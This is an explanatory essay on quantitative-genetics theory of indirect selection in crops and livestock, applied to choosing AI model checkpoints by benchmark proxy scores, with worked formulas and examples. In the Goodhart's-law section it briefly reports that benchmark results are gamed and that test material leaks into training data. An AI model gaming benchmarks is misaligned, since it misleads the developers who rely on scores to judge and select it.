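# Indirect selection in plant breeding as a model for choosing AI systems by proxy scores

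## Direct and indirect selection, in crops and in AI models

Indirect selection means choosing plants or animals by one trait, called the secondary trait, in order to improve another, called the target trait. Direct selection means choosing by the target trait itself. Quantitative geneticists, who study traits influenced by many genes, have worked out when indirect selection improves the target trait more than direct selection does, and when it improves it less. Developers of AI models make a similar choice when they pick a model by its test scores and hope it will perform well in use.

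Yield is the usual target, and it is hard to measure early. In 2018 soybean breeders at the University of Missouri planted 11,473 lines, each in one row about two and a half metres long. Harvesting and weighing every row was not feasible, and border effects distort the yields of single rows. The breeders chose largely by eye, keeping 1,773 lines for a yield trial in 2019 and 238 of those for 2020. Zhou, Beche and colleagues (2022), in *Improve Soybean Variety Selection Accuracy Using UAV-Based High-Throughput Phenotyping Technology*, flew a drone over the same fields, computed 38 features from its pictures and fitted a statistical model to the breeders' choices. The model selected 71% of the lines the breeders chose in the first year and 76% in the second. Among the lines the breeders had chosen, those the model also selected yielded 4 to 5% more in the following trial than those it did not.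 Nobody ran a yield trial on the lines the breeders rejected in 2018, so it is unknown how well selection from the pictures alone would have worked.

Wheat breeders also run short of seed. According to Fischer and Rebetzke's *Indirect selection for potential yield in early-generation, spaced plantings of wheat* (2018), a plot large enough to measure yield reliably needs at least 40 grams of seed, and a single plant from a recent cross cannot supply that much for every test. A breeder can weigh the single plant's grain instead, but the result is misleading. Plants in a mixed stand compete, and the agronomist Colin Donald argued that the traits that help a plant beat its neighbours often lower the yield of a field in which all the plants are alike. Plants that produce more grain in a mixed stand can therefore yield less per hectare when grown as a crop. Selecting plants by grain weight looks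 like direct selection for yield, but it is indirect selection on a poor secondary trait.

Selecting on an easily measured trait can work better than selecting on a bad measurement of the target. *Improving the efficiency of soybean breeding with high-throughput canopy phenotyping* looked back at how the 40 best lines in the advanced trials of 2017 and 2018 had been selected. Selection on yield in the early single rows had picked 6 of them, while selection that used canopy cover, the share of the ground under leaves early in the season, had picked 14. Harvesting errors, weather and plot damage had made many of the yield figures unreliable. The comparison somewhat favors canopy cover, because the 14 lines combine the picks of two canopy-based criteria and the 6 come from a single yield criterion.

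Suppose a developer has a few dozen saved versions of a language model from one training run and wants the version that will serve users best over the coming months. Trying each one on real users would take too long, so the developer runs standard tests on all of them and keeps the one with the best scores.

### The breeder's terms

A plant's phenotype is its observable or measurable traits, such as its height or grain yield. Its genotype is its genetic make-up. In the simplest model, the measured value is a sum, *P* = *G* + *E*, where *G* is the contribution of the genotype and *E* is the contribution of everything else, including soil, weather and measurement error. Breeding value is the part of *G* that a parent can pass on. Breeders define it as twice the difference between the average of the parent's offspring, from random mates, and the population average. The difference is doubled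 because each parent passes on only half of its genes.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a measured trait that comes from genetic differences. Broad-sense heritability is the genetic variance divided by the total variance of the measured trait, *V*(*G*) / *V*(*P*). Narrow-sense heritability counts only the additive part of the genetic variance, which is the variance of breeding values. For one population of winter wheat, *Identification of regions under selection and loci controlling agronomic traits* gives broad-sense values of 0.83 for plant height, 0.72 for heading date and 0.53 for yield, based on each line's average over its plots. *ADAM-Plant*, a program that simulates breeding schemes, assumes 0.2 to 0.3 for yield in a single plot. The two populations differ, but some gap is expected because averaging over plots cancels part of the environmental effect, *E*. Heritability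 depends on the population and the way the trait is measured, as well as on the trait itself.

A heritable secondary trait is useless for selection unless it is genetically correlated with the target, meaning that the genetic values of the two traits are correlated. Weight per grain in wheat is highly heritable but, as Fischer and Rebetzke note, usually unrelated to yield. The genetic correlation can differ from the correlation between the measurements, even in sign, because the environment can affect both traits. Plants on a fertile patch of soil grow both taller and heavier, which raises the measured correlation between height and weight regardless of the genetic correlation.

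Selection intensity is the difference between the average of the selected candidates and the average of all candidates, in standard deviations of the measured trait. It rises slowly with the number of candidates. *Repeated Multiview Imaging for Estimating Seedling Tiller Counts of Wheat Genotypes* describes a drone flight over 350 wheat genotypes in two plots each, and estimates that the same ground could hold more than 3,000 lines at one row per line. If a breeder keeps the best 20 on a trait that follows a bell curve, selection intensity is about 2.0 with 350 candidates and about 2.8 with 3,000. But one row gives a noisier reading than two plots, which lowers heritability. The breeder's equation, which *Field Phenomics* gives as the general measure of progress per cycle, multiplies heritability, selection intensity and the spread of the trait.

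*Field Phenotyping Strategies and Breeding for Adaptation of Rice to Drought* gives a checklist for choosing a secondary trait when breeding rice for drought. The trait must correlate genetically with yield under the droughts that farmers get, be highly heritable in the screening system, and vary among the lines. It should not be associated with poor yields in good years, and breeders must be able to measure it quickly and cheaply. Most of these criteria would also apply to choosing a test for AI models. For instance, a test on which every candidate scores 98% fails because the scores don't vary.

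### The developer's terms, and how they match

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, adopts a definition in which a benchmark combines test datasets with a metric and represents some task or ability. The metric usually summarizes a model's performance as a single number. Benchmarks cost little compared with other kinds of evaluation, and developers may run them regularly throughout a model's development. A benchmark result is a proxy score when someone uses it to choose between models.

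An AI model is a large set of numbers called weights. Pretraining is the long first phase of setting them, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later phase of training on narrower material, such as examples of good answers. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Model variants are versions from one project that differ in their data, settings or fine-tuning. A training recipe is the full set of those decisions. Checkpoints, variants and recipes can all be candidates for selection.

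| Breeding | AI evaluation | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Line or clone | Model variant or checkpoint | Close: both stay the same from one test to the next |
| Field trial | Evaluation run | Close |
| Secondary trait | Proxy score | Close |
| Farm | Deployment | Doubtful: developers add tools and instructions, and users bring new tasks |
| Heritability | Reliability | Doubtful: near the broad sense, far from the narrow |
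| Genotype | Weights, or training recipe | Doubtful: one recipe run twice gives two different models |
| Breeding value | None that is settled | Doubtful |

Reliability is the share of variation in a score that reflects lasting differences between candidates rather than measurement noise. If the ranking of the models changes when a developer uses a new set of questions, reliability is low, just as heritability is low when a second plot reverses the ranking of two lines. Reliability and heritability are nearly the same for clones or inbred lines in a trial. They differ once the breeder makes a cross, because narrow-sense heritability concerns the resemblance between parents and offspring, and a reliable benchmark score carries no information about offspring.

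### Three things that "selecting on a proxy" can mean

People who argue about proxies often fail to distinguish between three acts. One is choosing among finished candidates. When the Missouri breeders cut 1,773 lines to 238, they didn't change any of the lines, so the selection could disappoint only if the measurements were noisy or tracked the wrong thing. The same is true when a developer releases one of twelve checkpoints.

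Choosing parents for the next round is different because a parent is valued for what it passes on after crossing has reshuffled its genes, so the breeder would like to know its breeding value. The wheat programme that *ADAM-Plant* simulates starts a new cycle every year for 25 years. Each cycle begins with 20 parent lines, whose descendants go through seven generations of self-fertilisation, with yield trials in the later ones. AI developers do something comparable when they start the next fine-tuning run from the best checkpoint or reuse a winning recipe for a larger model. Unlike a wheat parent, though, a checkpoint passes on all of its weights, which training then alters.

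Developers can also train directly on the proxy. Every training algorithm needs some measure of good performance, which a formula called the loss function supplies (University of Bonn interview, 2023). Training repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Breeders have no equivalent, because measuring a proxy, for example by photographing a canopy, doesn't change the plant's genes.

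A single project can use one benchmark in all these roles. A team may pick a checkpoint by its score, build the next version from that checkpoint, and then add training data that resemble the benchmark's questions. After that, a high score is weaker evidence than it was at the start. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 critical studies of benchmarks, and the recurring complaints they list include test material leaking into training data and results being gamed.

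### Goodhart's law and proxy failure

Goodhart's law is the general warning against relying on proxies. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, and is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Economists, biologists and machine-learning researchers have all found versions of it. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2023), John, Caldwell and colleagues ask whether one mechanism underlies them all.

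They think so, and call it proxy failure. They open with Hanoi in 1902, where the French colonial government paid a bounty for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. Residents cut off tails and let the animals go, and some began to breed rats. In the article's terms, a regulator (the government) has a goal (fewer rats) and rewards or selects agents (the residents) by a proxy (tails). They claim that any such arrangement creates pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal if the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal. Feedback then favours whatever raises the proxy most easily.

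This can happen without anyone intending it. Some male birds have evolved feather structures that make their colours look richer without more of the pigment that females seem to use as a sign of quality. Some weeds have come to resemble the crops they grow among because people pulled up the ones that looked different. The definitions also fit a wheat breeder who selects single plants by their grain. Height and early vigour raise this proxy by helping a plant compete with its neighbours, but they do little or nothing for the yield of a field.

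John and colleagues qualify their claim. By "failure" they can mean only a partial divergence between proxy and goal, and pressure toward failure does not guarantee it. Some proxies inflate but remain informative, and others have such a direct causal link to the goal that they cannot be faked. A regulator that itself faces selection, as a firm does in a market, has to keep its proxies at least roughly aligned with its goal. They write that the idea that divergence is greater in more complex systems has not been rigorously tested, and that they do not know what a formal model of the common mechanism would look like. They leave a full treatment of AI to others. The article is therefore useful for identifying what can go wrong, but it does not help estimate how much. A breeder could not use it to calculate whether selecting for canopy cover will raise or lower yield in next year's trial.

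It also groups rewarding and selecting together, but a comparison with breeding must distinguish them. An earlier model, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018), separates them. Its agents divide their effort between the proxy and the goal. Competition can discourage goal-oriented agents more than others, so that a larger share of the population's total effort goes to the proxy, or it can replace them with the offspring of agents who favor the proxy. Proxy and goal diverge further under stronger competition. The shift through replacement depends on offspring resembling their parents.

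More recently and more cautiously, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a positive correlation between proxy and target does not show that maximising the proxy will maximise the target, but it does not follow that every proxy becomes harmful under pressure. Fernández-Dols (2024), in a commentary on the proxy failure article, objects to describing proxies as succeeding or failing at all, because he thinks most goals are too abstract and ambiguous for any single measure to capture. A theory of indirect selection presupposes a target that somebody can measure at least some of the time. The objection therefore has little force for wheat, where someone eventually weighs the grain, but more for AI, because "useful to people" has no agreed unit.

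### Statistics or heredity

Where such a target exists, the breeders' theory goes further than Goodhart's law because it gives numerical predictions. Some of these predictions concern only existing candidates. To predict the yield of the tenth of lines with the most canopy cover, a breeder needs to know how reliable the cover measurement is, how closely the lasting values of the two traits are correlated, and how much yield varies among the lines. The same calculation works for AI model checkpoints if the relation between proxy and target is roughly linear.

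Other results depend on how plants reproduce. Fischer and Rebetzke cite a calculation by Bernardo of how well an early line predicts the fully inbred line that descends from it. Assuming no dominance between gene versions, the genetic correlation is 0.71 if the early line descends from a plant in the second generation after a cross, and 0.94 if it descends from one in the fourth. These figures depend on self-fertilisation halving, on average, the share of genes at which a plant carries two different versions. Fine-tuning has no equivalent process. Whether a breeding result applies to AI models therefore depends on whether its derivation needs only statistics or also heredity.

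## The equation for a correlated response

The formulas for direct and indirect selection both come from a regression line, which gives the expected value of one quantity for each value of another. The slope is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the predictor. The covariance is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.

### Selecting on the target itself

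A breeder who selects on yield sees the measured value, *P*, but wants to know the breeding value, *A*. If a plant's surroundings are unrelated to its genes, the covariance of *A* and *P* equals the variance of *A*, because the environmental part of *P* adds nothing to it. Dividing this covariance by the variance of *P* gives the narrow-sense heritability, *h*². A plant that measures 10 units above average therefore has an expected breeding value 10 × *h*² units above average. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* points out that, for this reason, the offspring of exceptional parents are generally less exceptional than their parents.

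The selected plants as a group lead the average by the selection intensity, *i*, times the standard deviation of the measurements, *σ*P. Multiplying that lead by the slope gives the direct response, which is the expected gain in the next generation:

*R* = *i* × *h*² × *σ*P

On a bell curve, keeping the top 5% gives an intensity of 2.06, and keeping the top quarter gives 1.27. Since *h* × *σ*P equals *σ*A, the standard deviation of the breeding values, the response can also be written as *i* × *h* × *σ*A, which the chapter describes as intensity times accuracy times usable variation. Accuracy is the correlation between what the breeder measures and the breeding value the breeder wants. For one measurement of the target, it equals *h*, the square root of heritability.

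### Selecting on a secondary trait

Now let the breeder measure a secondary trait X and hope for a gain in the target trait Y. The regression is of Y's breeding value on X's measurement. If the environmental part of X is unrelated to the genes for Y, the covariance comes only from the two breeding values, and it equals *r*G × *σ*A(X) × *σ*A(Y), where *r*G is the genetic correlation. Dividing by the variance of the X measurements, and using the fact that *σ*A(X) is *h*X × *σ*P(X), gives the slope:

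slope = *r*G × *h*X × *σ*A(Y) / *σ*P(X)

The selected plants lead in X by *i*X × *σ*P(X). Multiplying the lead by the slope cancels *σ*P(X) and leaves the correlated response:

*CR* = *i*X × *h*X × *r*G × *σ*A(Y) = *i*X × *h*X × *h*Y × *r*G × *σ*P(Y)

Nobody has measured the target on these plants, but its heritability still appears in the equation. It only converts the spread of Y's measurements into the spread of its breeding values. The product *r*G × *h*X × *h*Y takes the place of the direct formula's *h*², so breeders call it the co-heritability.

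*Selection on Multiple Traits* (Walsh, 2023) gives an example of the mistake this formula prevents. Trait X has a heritability of 0.5 and trait Y of 0.3. The breeder selects on X, and the selected parents are 10 units above the population average in X and, because the measurements are correlated, 5 units above it in Y. The next generation should gain 5 units in X. The response in Y could be positive, negative or zero, so it would be a mistake to multiply 0.3 by 5 and predict a gain of 1.5 units. The parents' advantage in Y may have come from good soil, which their offspring do not inherit.

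How far the measured correlation can mislead follows from a formula in Isik (2009), in *Genetic Correlations and Correlated Response*, a set of course notes on forest genetics:

*r*P = *r*G × *h*X × *h*Y + *r*E × √((1 − *h*²X) × (1 − *h*²Y))

Here *r*P is the correlation between the measurements and *r*E is the correlation between their environmental parts, which reflects shared error. Suppose the heritabilities are 0.6 for X and 0.2 for Y, and the genetic correlation is 0.6. The genetic term then contributes only 0.21 to the measured correlation. If *r*E is −0.37, the measured correlation is zero, and a breeder who relied on it would discard a useful secondary trait. If the genetic correlation were zero and *r*E were 0.5, the measurements would correlate at 0.28, but selection on X would not improve Y. Walsh notes that genetic and environmental correlations often have the same sign and similar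 size, and that the environmental one dominates when either heritability is low. Low heritability of the target is also one of the main reasons for selecting indirectly.

### When indirect selection gains more

Dividing the correlated response by the direct response cancels the spread of the target's breeding values. What remains is the relative efficiency:

*CR* / *R* = (*i*X / *i*Y) × *r*G × (*h*X / *h*Y)

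Indirect selection gains more than direct selection when this ratio exceeds 1, which happens when *r*G is larger than (*i*Y × *h*Y) / (*i*X × *h*X). Because a genetic correlation cannot exceed 1, the secondary trait must be more heritable than the target if both are selected at equal intensity. It can be less heritable than the target if selection on it is sufficiently more intense.

The heritabilities above were 0.2 for the target and 0.6 for the secondary trait. If the genetic correlation is 0.6, the relative efficiency at equal intensity is 0.6 × √(0.6/0.2), or 1.04, so the two methods are nearly equal. But a breeder who needs 20 parents might be able to afford yield plots for 100 candidates, or the cheaper measurement for 400. Direct selection would then keep the top 20%, with an intensity of 1.40, and indirect selection the top 5%, with an intensity of 2.06. This raises the relative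 efficiency to 1.53. If measured yields have a standard deviation of one tonne per hectare, direct selection should gain 0.28 tonnes per hectare in a generation and indirect selection 0.43.

The advantage shrinks in proportion to the genetic correlation:

| Genetic correlation | Relative efficiency, equal intensity | Relative efficiency, top 5% against top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.56 | 2.29 |
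| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 1.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

The break-even correlation is 0.58 at equal intensity and 0.39 with the cheaper measurement. When the correlation is negative, selecting for more X lowers Y, so the breeder should select for less X. A strong negative correlation is therefore as useful as a strong positive one if the breeder knows the sign.

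If a measurement is inexpensive, a breeder can also use the savings to measure each candidate several times. This raises accuracy but lowers intensity, because fewer candidates can be measured. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives the example of a breeder who has time for 500 measurements and must keep 50 parents. Measuring 500 candidates once lets the breeder keep the top 10%, for an intensity of 1.75. Measuring 100 candidates five times requires keeping half of them, which reduces intensity to 0.79. If a fifth of the variation in single measurements comes from lasting differences between candidates, averaging five measurements multiplies accuracy by 1.67, but the response is still a quarter smaller than with single measurements.

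Time can matter as much as money. The animal-breeding lecture *Genetic Correlation Genotype by Environment Interaction* divides each response by the generation interval, the time from one generation of parents to the next. Suppose a seedling trait has a relative efficiency of 0.52 per generation, as in the 0.3 row of the table. If selecting on it cuts the cycle from two years to one, its relative efficiency per year is 1.04.

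The same lecture uses Atlantic salmon to show how easily the better choice between direct and indirect selection can change. The breeder wants heavier fish and can select on length, which has a heritability of 0.16 and a genetic correlation with weight of 0.95. If weight has a heritability of 0.09, selecting on length gains 27% more weight than selecting on weight does. If the heritability of weight is 0.39 and nothing else changes, selecting on length gains 39% less, because direct selection on weight works better. If the heritability of weight is 0.09 but the genetic correlation is only 0.15, selecting on length gains 80% less.

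Averaging can also bring the efficiency of indirect selection close to that of direct selection. Isik describes a drilling tool, the Resistograph, that estimates the density of a tree's wood. For single trees, its readings have a heritability of 0.29, against 0.61 for measured density, and a genetic correlation of 0.95 with density, so the relative efficiency of selecting on them is 0.655. For family averages, the heritabilities are 0.79 and 0.81, and the relative efficiency is 0.94. Selecting families on the tool's readings therefore requires only about 6% more selection intensity to match the gain from selecting on measured density.

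The advantage is much rarer when the secondary trait has no edge in heritability. Annicchiarico and Calastri (2026), in *Legume breeding for intercropping is indispensable*, reviewed 13 data sets on legumes such as clover, beans and peas. Breeders usually test legumes in a pure stand, though many farmers grow them mixed with grasses or cereals, so pure-stand yield can be treated as the secondary trait and yield in the mixture as the target. The genetic correlation between the two averaged 0.60, and their average heritabilities were nearly equal, at 0.61 and 0.60. Where relative efficiency could be calculated, it averaged 0.61 and ranged from 0.42 to 1.07. It exceeded 1 only for cowpea grown with sorghum, where the correlation was 0.83 and heritability was 0.80 in the pure stand and 0.49 in the mixture.

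### What the formulas assume

The regression has to be a straight line. If it bends, the average lead of the selected group is not enough to predict the response, because two groups with the same average but different spreads can have different offspring averages. For example, yield might rise with plant height only until tall plants start to fall over. A line fitted to ordinary plants would then be wrong for the tallest, which are the plants that very strong selection for height favors.

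The regression is linear if the measurements and breeding values follow a bivariate normal distribution, and roughly normal values make a straight line more likely. The usual selection intensities, such as 2.06 for the top 5%, also assume a normal distribution. Selection disturbs normality. This is one reason *Short-term Changes in the Mean* treats the response over one generation as reasonably predictable and the response over many generations as far less predictable.

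Heritabilities and genetic correlations must also describe the population under selection. Gaydos, Heckman and colleagues (2013), in *Visualizing Genetic Constraints*, note that genetic variances depend on the population and the generation. Beavis, Lamkey and Mahama, in *Selection Response*, a chapter on plant breeding, therefore want any reported heritability to specify the genotypes the breeder selects among and the environments where the response will appear. The legume data show why the environment matters. The genetic correlation between yield alone and yield in the mixture was lower when the companion crop suppressed the legume more, and the degree of suppression accounted for 67% of the variation in the correlation. A correlation estimated for clover under weak competition would be too high for clover under strong competition.

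Another assumption concerns only reproduction. The selected parents must leave equal numbers of offspring, or the breeder must allow for the difference. In an example from *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, five selected parents average 7 units above the population mean and the trait has a heritability of 0.3, so the expected gain is 2.1 units. But the best parent leaves one offspring and the two weakest leave five each. When the parents are weighted by their number of offspring, they average only 4.7 units above the population mean, and the expected gain falls to 1.41.

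### Why the genetic correlation is hard to pin down

Breeders can't observe breeding values directly, so they infer them from relatives. If parents with a high value of X tend to have offspring with a high value of Y, the two traits share some genetic basis, and the strength of that tendency gives an estimate of the genetic covariance. To get the genetic correlation, breeders divide this by the product of the genetic standard deviations of X and Y. All three quantities are estimates with errors. When one of the genetic variances is small, a modest error in it can greatly change the estimated correlation, which can even fall outside the range from −1 to 1.

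More families solve the problem in principle, but the number needed is large. Livestock breeders often select among purebred animals although farms keep crossbred ones, and the loss depends on the genetic correlation between purebred and crossbred performance. Bijma and Bastiaansen (2014), in *Standard error of the genetic correlation*, calculate a loss of about 10% of the response if that correlation is 0.9 and about 30% if it is 0.7. Distinguishing these two correlations takes a standard error of no more than about 0.05, which usually requires more than 100 sires with offspring of both kinds. With 100 sires, heritabilities of 0.1, a true correlation of 0.4 and 40 offspring of each kind per sire, the standard error is still about 0.2. These figures are for traits measured on different animals, and measuring both traits on the same animals usually gives a smaller error.

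Plant breeders can copy their candidates, which helps them estimate a correlation, but they also need many candidates. *Genotype by environment interaction for growth and Dothistroma resistance* simulated radiata pine trials at different sites. The standard error of the estimated correlation between sites was below 0.1 when the sites shared 35 to 50 families with ten clones each. When they shared 5 to 15 families with two clones each, the standard error rose to between 0.2 and 0.27, and the estimate fell from about 0.58 to about 0.5.

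Relative efficiency is proportional to the genetic correlation, so it has at least the same proportional uncertainty. Isik gives an approximate standard error for the correlation, (1 − *r*²G)/√2 times the square root of the product of the two heritabilities' relative errors. In the example with heritabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, if their standard errors are 0.08 and 0.12, the genetic correlation of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.13. Two standard errors either way take the relative efficiency at equal intensity from 0.6 to 1.5, even if the heritabilities in the ratio are exactly right. The breeder cannot tell whether indirect selection would reduce the gain by two-fifths or increase it by half. With the cheaper measurement, the range is roughly 0.9 to 2.2, so indirect selection is much more likely to increase the gain. An advantage that comes from intensity is safer than one that comes from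 an estimated correlation, because the breeder can count the candidates.

Comparing many possible secondary traits and picking the one with the highest predicted efficiency also introduces bias, because the data are likely to have overestimated that trait's correlation. *Nitrogen use efficiency in bread wheat*, which compared 50 wheat genotypes under full and reduced fertilisation, contains an extreme case. Selection under full fertilisation looked better than direct selection for only one of the measured traits. Its predicted efficiency was 1.18, but its estimated genetic correlation was 1.05, which is impossible. Cutting the correlation to 1 would lower the efficiency to 1.12. Most of this advantage came from the higher heritability under full fertilisation, so some of it may be real, but the true correlation could also be well below 1.

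*Genetic Variation in Fruit-to-Grain Conversion Efficiency in Coffea canephora* found a genetic correlation of −0.73 between the proportion of grain in ripe coffee fruit and the weight of fruit needed to fill a bag. The grain proportion is easier to measure, so it is an attractive secondary trait. But the article warns that its method gave no measure of uncertainty and that readers should be cautious about the advice to select indirectly.

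### One choice among finished models

A developer who picks one of several finished models by a proxy score can use the same regression. The score is the sum of a lasting part and noise, and the square root of its reliability takes the place of *h*X. The true correlation is the correlation between the lasting part of the score and the model's true performance on the target, and it takes the place of *r*G. The expected gain over an average candidate is then:

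expected gain = intensity × √reliability × true correlation × standard deviation of true target performance

Suppose a developer has twelve checkpoints and wants the one that completes the largest share of users' tasks. The true standard deviation of that share among the checkpoints is 5 percentage points. Picking the best of twelve gives an intensity of about 1.63 if the scores follow a bell curve. If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.6 with task completion, choosing by it should gain about 4.4 points. A short trial with real users might have a reliability of only 0.3, and choosing by it would gain about 4.5 points. If the developer can run the trial on only four of the checkpoints, intensity drops to 1.03 and the gain to 2.8 points. The benchmark then has a relative efficiency of about 1.55 because it covers more candidates, which is also how cheap measurement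 helped the breeder.

This calculation does not require reproduction, so it does not depend on how closely offspring resemble their parents or how many copies each parent leaves. The gain is the difference between the chosen checkpoint and the average checkpoint, and it exists as soon as the developer chooses. The statistical assumptions all still apply. In particular, the reliability and the correlation must come from candidates like those being compared, because a correlation across models of very different sizes may be much higher than the one among twelve checkpoints from a single run.

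Shared error can also arise when evaluating AI systems. Suppose the benchmark and the user trial both rely on the same automatic grader, which gives higher scores to long answers. Models that write at length will score well on both, and the measured correlation will overstate how well the benchmark tracks what users need. Repeating the benchmark won't expose the problem, because the grader has the same bias every time and reliability stays high. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, a developer can recover the true correlation by dividing the measured one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Annicchiarico and Calastri use the equivalent formula for some of the legume data sets. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, a measured correlation of 0.3 would mean a true one of about 0.6. An estimate from twelve checkpoints would be very imprecise, with a standard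 error of about 0.19 even if the measurements were perfect.

### Clones and inbred lines

A breeder choosing among clones or inbred lines is in the position closest to the developer's. A potato grower plants pieces of tuber, and each new plant has the same genes as the old one. An inbred wheat line has fertilised itself for so many generations that its two copies of almost every gene are identical, so its seeds reproduce it nearly unchanged. In both cases the farmer gets what the breeder tested, but grows it in a different field.

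The response formula uses a different heritability for clones and pure lines. Crossing can break up favourable combinations of genes, so narrow-sense heritability (*h*²) leaves out their value, but a clone keeps them. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* derives the response for clones and pure lines as *R* = *H*² × *S*, where *H*² is the broad-sense heritability and *S* is the selected group's lead over the average. *H*² is never smaller than *h*², so one round of selection gains at least as much among clones as in a crossing population with the same variances. The equation for the correlated response also changes, using the correlation between total genetic values, not breeding values alone.

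Copying a model's weights copies everything the training produced, including interactions among the weights that nobody understands. All lasting differences between candidates therefore count toward the gain, as they do for clones, so reliability corresponds to broad-sense heritability. A developer can release a model without knowing which part of its advantage would survive further training.

Plant breeders also have a useful way of working out what raises this kind of heritability. Beavis and colleagues give the formula for a line's average over several environments, with several plots in each:

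*H* = *V*(*G*) / (*V*(*G*) + *V*(*GE*)/*E* + *V*(*ε*)/(*r* × *E*))

Here *E* is the number of environments, *r* the number of plots in each, *V*(*ε*) the variance of plot error, and *V*(*GE*) the variance from genotype-by-environment interaction, meaning that the differences between lines change from one environment to another. Suppose *V*(*G*) and *V*(*GE*) are both 1 and *V*(*ε*) is 4. Four plots in one environment give a heritability of 0.33, and one plot in each of four environments gives 0.44. Adding plots in a single environment can never raise heritability above 0.5. For a benchmark, plots correspond roughly to questions of one kind and environments to kinds of task. Adding ten thousand questions of the same kind removes noise but not the effect of a model's particular skill at that kind of question. A reliability estimate from repeated runs of one benchmark counts that skill as a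 lasting difference, so the loss appears instead as a lower true correlation with the target.

Selection among clones quickly uses up the variation, and without crossing, only mutation supplies more. Selection among checkpoints has a similar limit. A developer who has found the best of twelve checkpoints can't gain anything further by choosing among the same twelve again, except by correcting a mistake. Further progress needs new candidates, and this equation doesn't show whether models trained from the winner will inherit its advantage.

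## Selection indices and the traits they leave out

A breeder who has measured both the target trait and a secondary one can combine them in a selection index, which gives each measurement a weight and adds them together. The breeder then ranks candidates by the sum. H. Fairfield Smith worked out the best weights for wheat lines in 1936 and Lanoy Hazel did the same for livestock in 1943, so the result is called the Smith-Hazel index.

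### The Smith-Hazel index

The breeder first writes down the goal as a sum, *T* = *a*₁*g*₁ + *a*₂*g*₂ + …, where each *g* is a candidate's genetic value for a trait and each *a* is what one unit of that trait is worth. Nobody can observe *T*. What the breeder has is the measurements, *x*, and from these the index *I* = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …. The weights that make *I* correlate as closely as possible with *T* are:

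*b* = *P*⁻¹*Ga*

Here *P*, which earlier stood for a single measured value, is the matrix of variances and covariances of the measurements. *G* holds the genetic covariances, with a row for each measured trait and a column for each trait in the goal. The vector *a* lists the values, and the vector *b* lists the weights. The formula is a multiple regression of the goal on the measurements. *Ga* gives the covariance of each measurement with the goal, and multiplying by the inverse of *P* avoids double-counting information that the measurements share.

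The measured traits can be different from the valued traits. If only one entry of *a* is nonzero, the index improves a single trait and uses the others as evidence about it. If several entries are nonzero, the index trades valued traits off against each other.

For a single target, the relative-efficiency example has a heritability of 0.2 for the target and 0.6 for the secondary trait, a genetic correlation of 0.6, and uncorrelated errors. With both measurements scaled to a standard deviation of 1, their covariance is 0.21. The covariance with the target's breeding value is 0.20 for the target's own measurement and 0.21 for the secondary trait. Solving for *b* gives weights of 0.16 and 0.17. *Genetic change of multiple traits* (van der Werf, 2005) shows that the accuracy of such an index is its standard deviation divided by the target's genetic standard deviation, which here is 0.26/0.45,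 or 0.59. The target measurement alone has an accuracy of 0.45 and the secondary trait alone 0.46. At equal intensity, the index should therefore gain 31% more than direct selection. Errors that push both measurements in the same direction would shrink that advantage.

The weights don't have to be exact. In this example, simply adding the two scaled measurements gives the same accuracy to two decimal places.

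Geraldi's *Selection Indices for Population Improvement Programmes* describes an experiment with 40 maize families. Heritability was 0.38 for grain yield and 0.80 for the number of tassel branches, and the genetic correlation between the two traits was −0.72. Tassel branches have no value to a farmer, so their economic weight is zero, but the index gives them a weight of −2.65 per branch, against 0.30 per gram of grain. The expected yield response is 6.5% from selecting on either trait alone and 8.6% from selecting on the index. One of the eight families selected by the index would not have been selected on either trait alone. The yield responses are forecasts based on the same estimates that set the weights, so they probably overstate how well the index performs.

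### When the breeder wants two things

Geraldi warns that a rice breeder who selects only for the number of grains per panicle will end up with smaller panicles or lighter grains. Wheat breeders have a similar problem, because bakers want protein and high-yielding wheats tend to have less of it in the grain. Suppose yield has a heritability of 0.4 and protein 0.6, the genetic correlation between them is −0.5, and the errors are uncorrelated. The table gives the expected change in each trait for one unit of selection intensity, in standard deviations of the measurement.

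| Selection on | Yield | Protein |
|---|---|---|
| Yield measurement alone | +0.40 | −0.24 |
| Index that values only yield | +0.43 | −0.43 |
| Index that values both equally | 0.00 | +0.43 |
| Index that holds protein constant | +0.31 | 0.00 |
| Index for equal gains in both | +0.19 | +0.19 |

The second row shows that an index that is better at improving its single target can also do more damage to traits outside that target. Low protein is evidence of high yield, so the index gives protein a negative weight. Compared with selecting on yield alone, it gains 7% more yield and loses 74% more protein.

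In the third row, a breeder who values the two traits equally, per standard deviation, gets no yield gain. Protein is more heritable, so it responds more readily to selection, and its negative correlation with yield cancels the gain yield would otherwise have made.

Oscar Kempthorne and Arne Nordskog proposed the restricted index in 1959. It maximizes progress toward the goal while holding certain traits constant. Holding protein constant reduces the yield gain by 29% compared with the best yield index. The restriction implicitly gives protein about half the value of yield, because an ordinary index with those values would produce the same ranking. *Selection Response Due to Different Combination of Antagonistic Milk, Beef, and Morphological Traits* applies such restrictions to Alpine Grey cattle. One of its scenarios gives weight only to milk and beef traits but restricts change in four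 others, including udder conformation and rear legs.

In John Pesek and Robert Baker's 1969 desired-gains index, the breeder specifies the gains wanted, *d*, instead of assigning values to the traits. If the measured traits are also the goal traits, the weights are *b* = *G*⁻¹*d*. These weights fix only the proportions of the gains, and the size of the gains depends on the intensity of selection and the data. The last row of the table shows the index for equal gains, which is equivalent to valuing yield 1.5 times as much as protein. If the two traits are equally valuable, the total gain is 11% lower than with the ordinary index. The method also inverts the estimated genetic covariances, which can magnify their errors.

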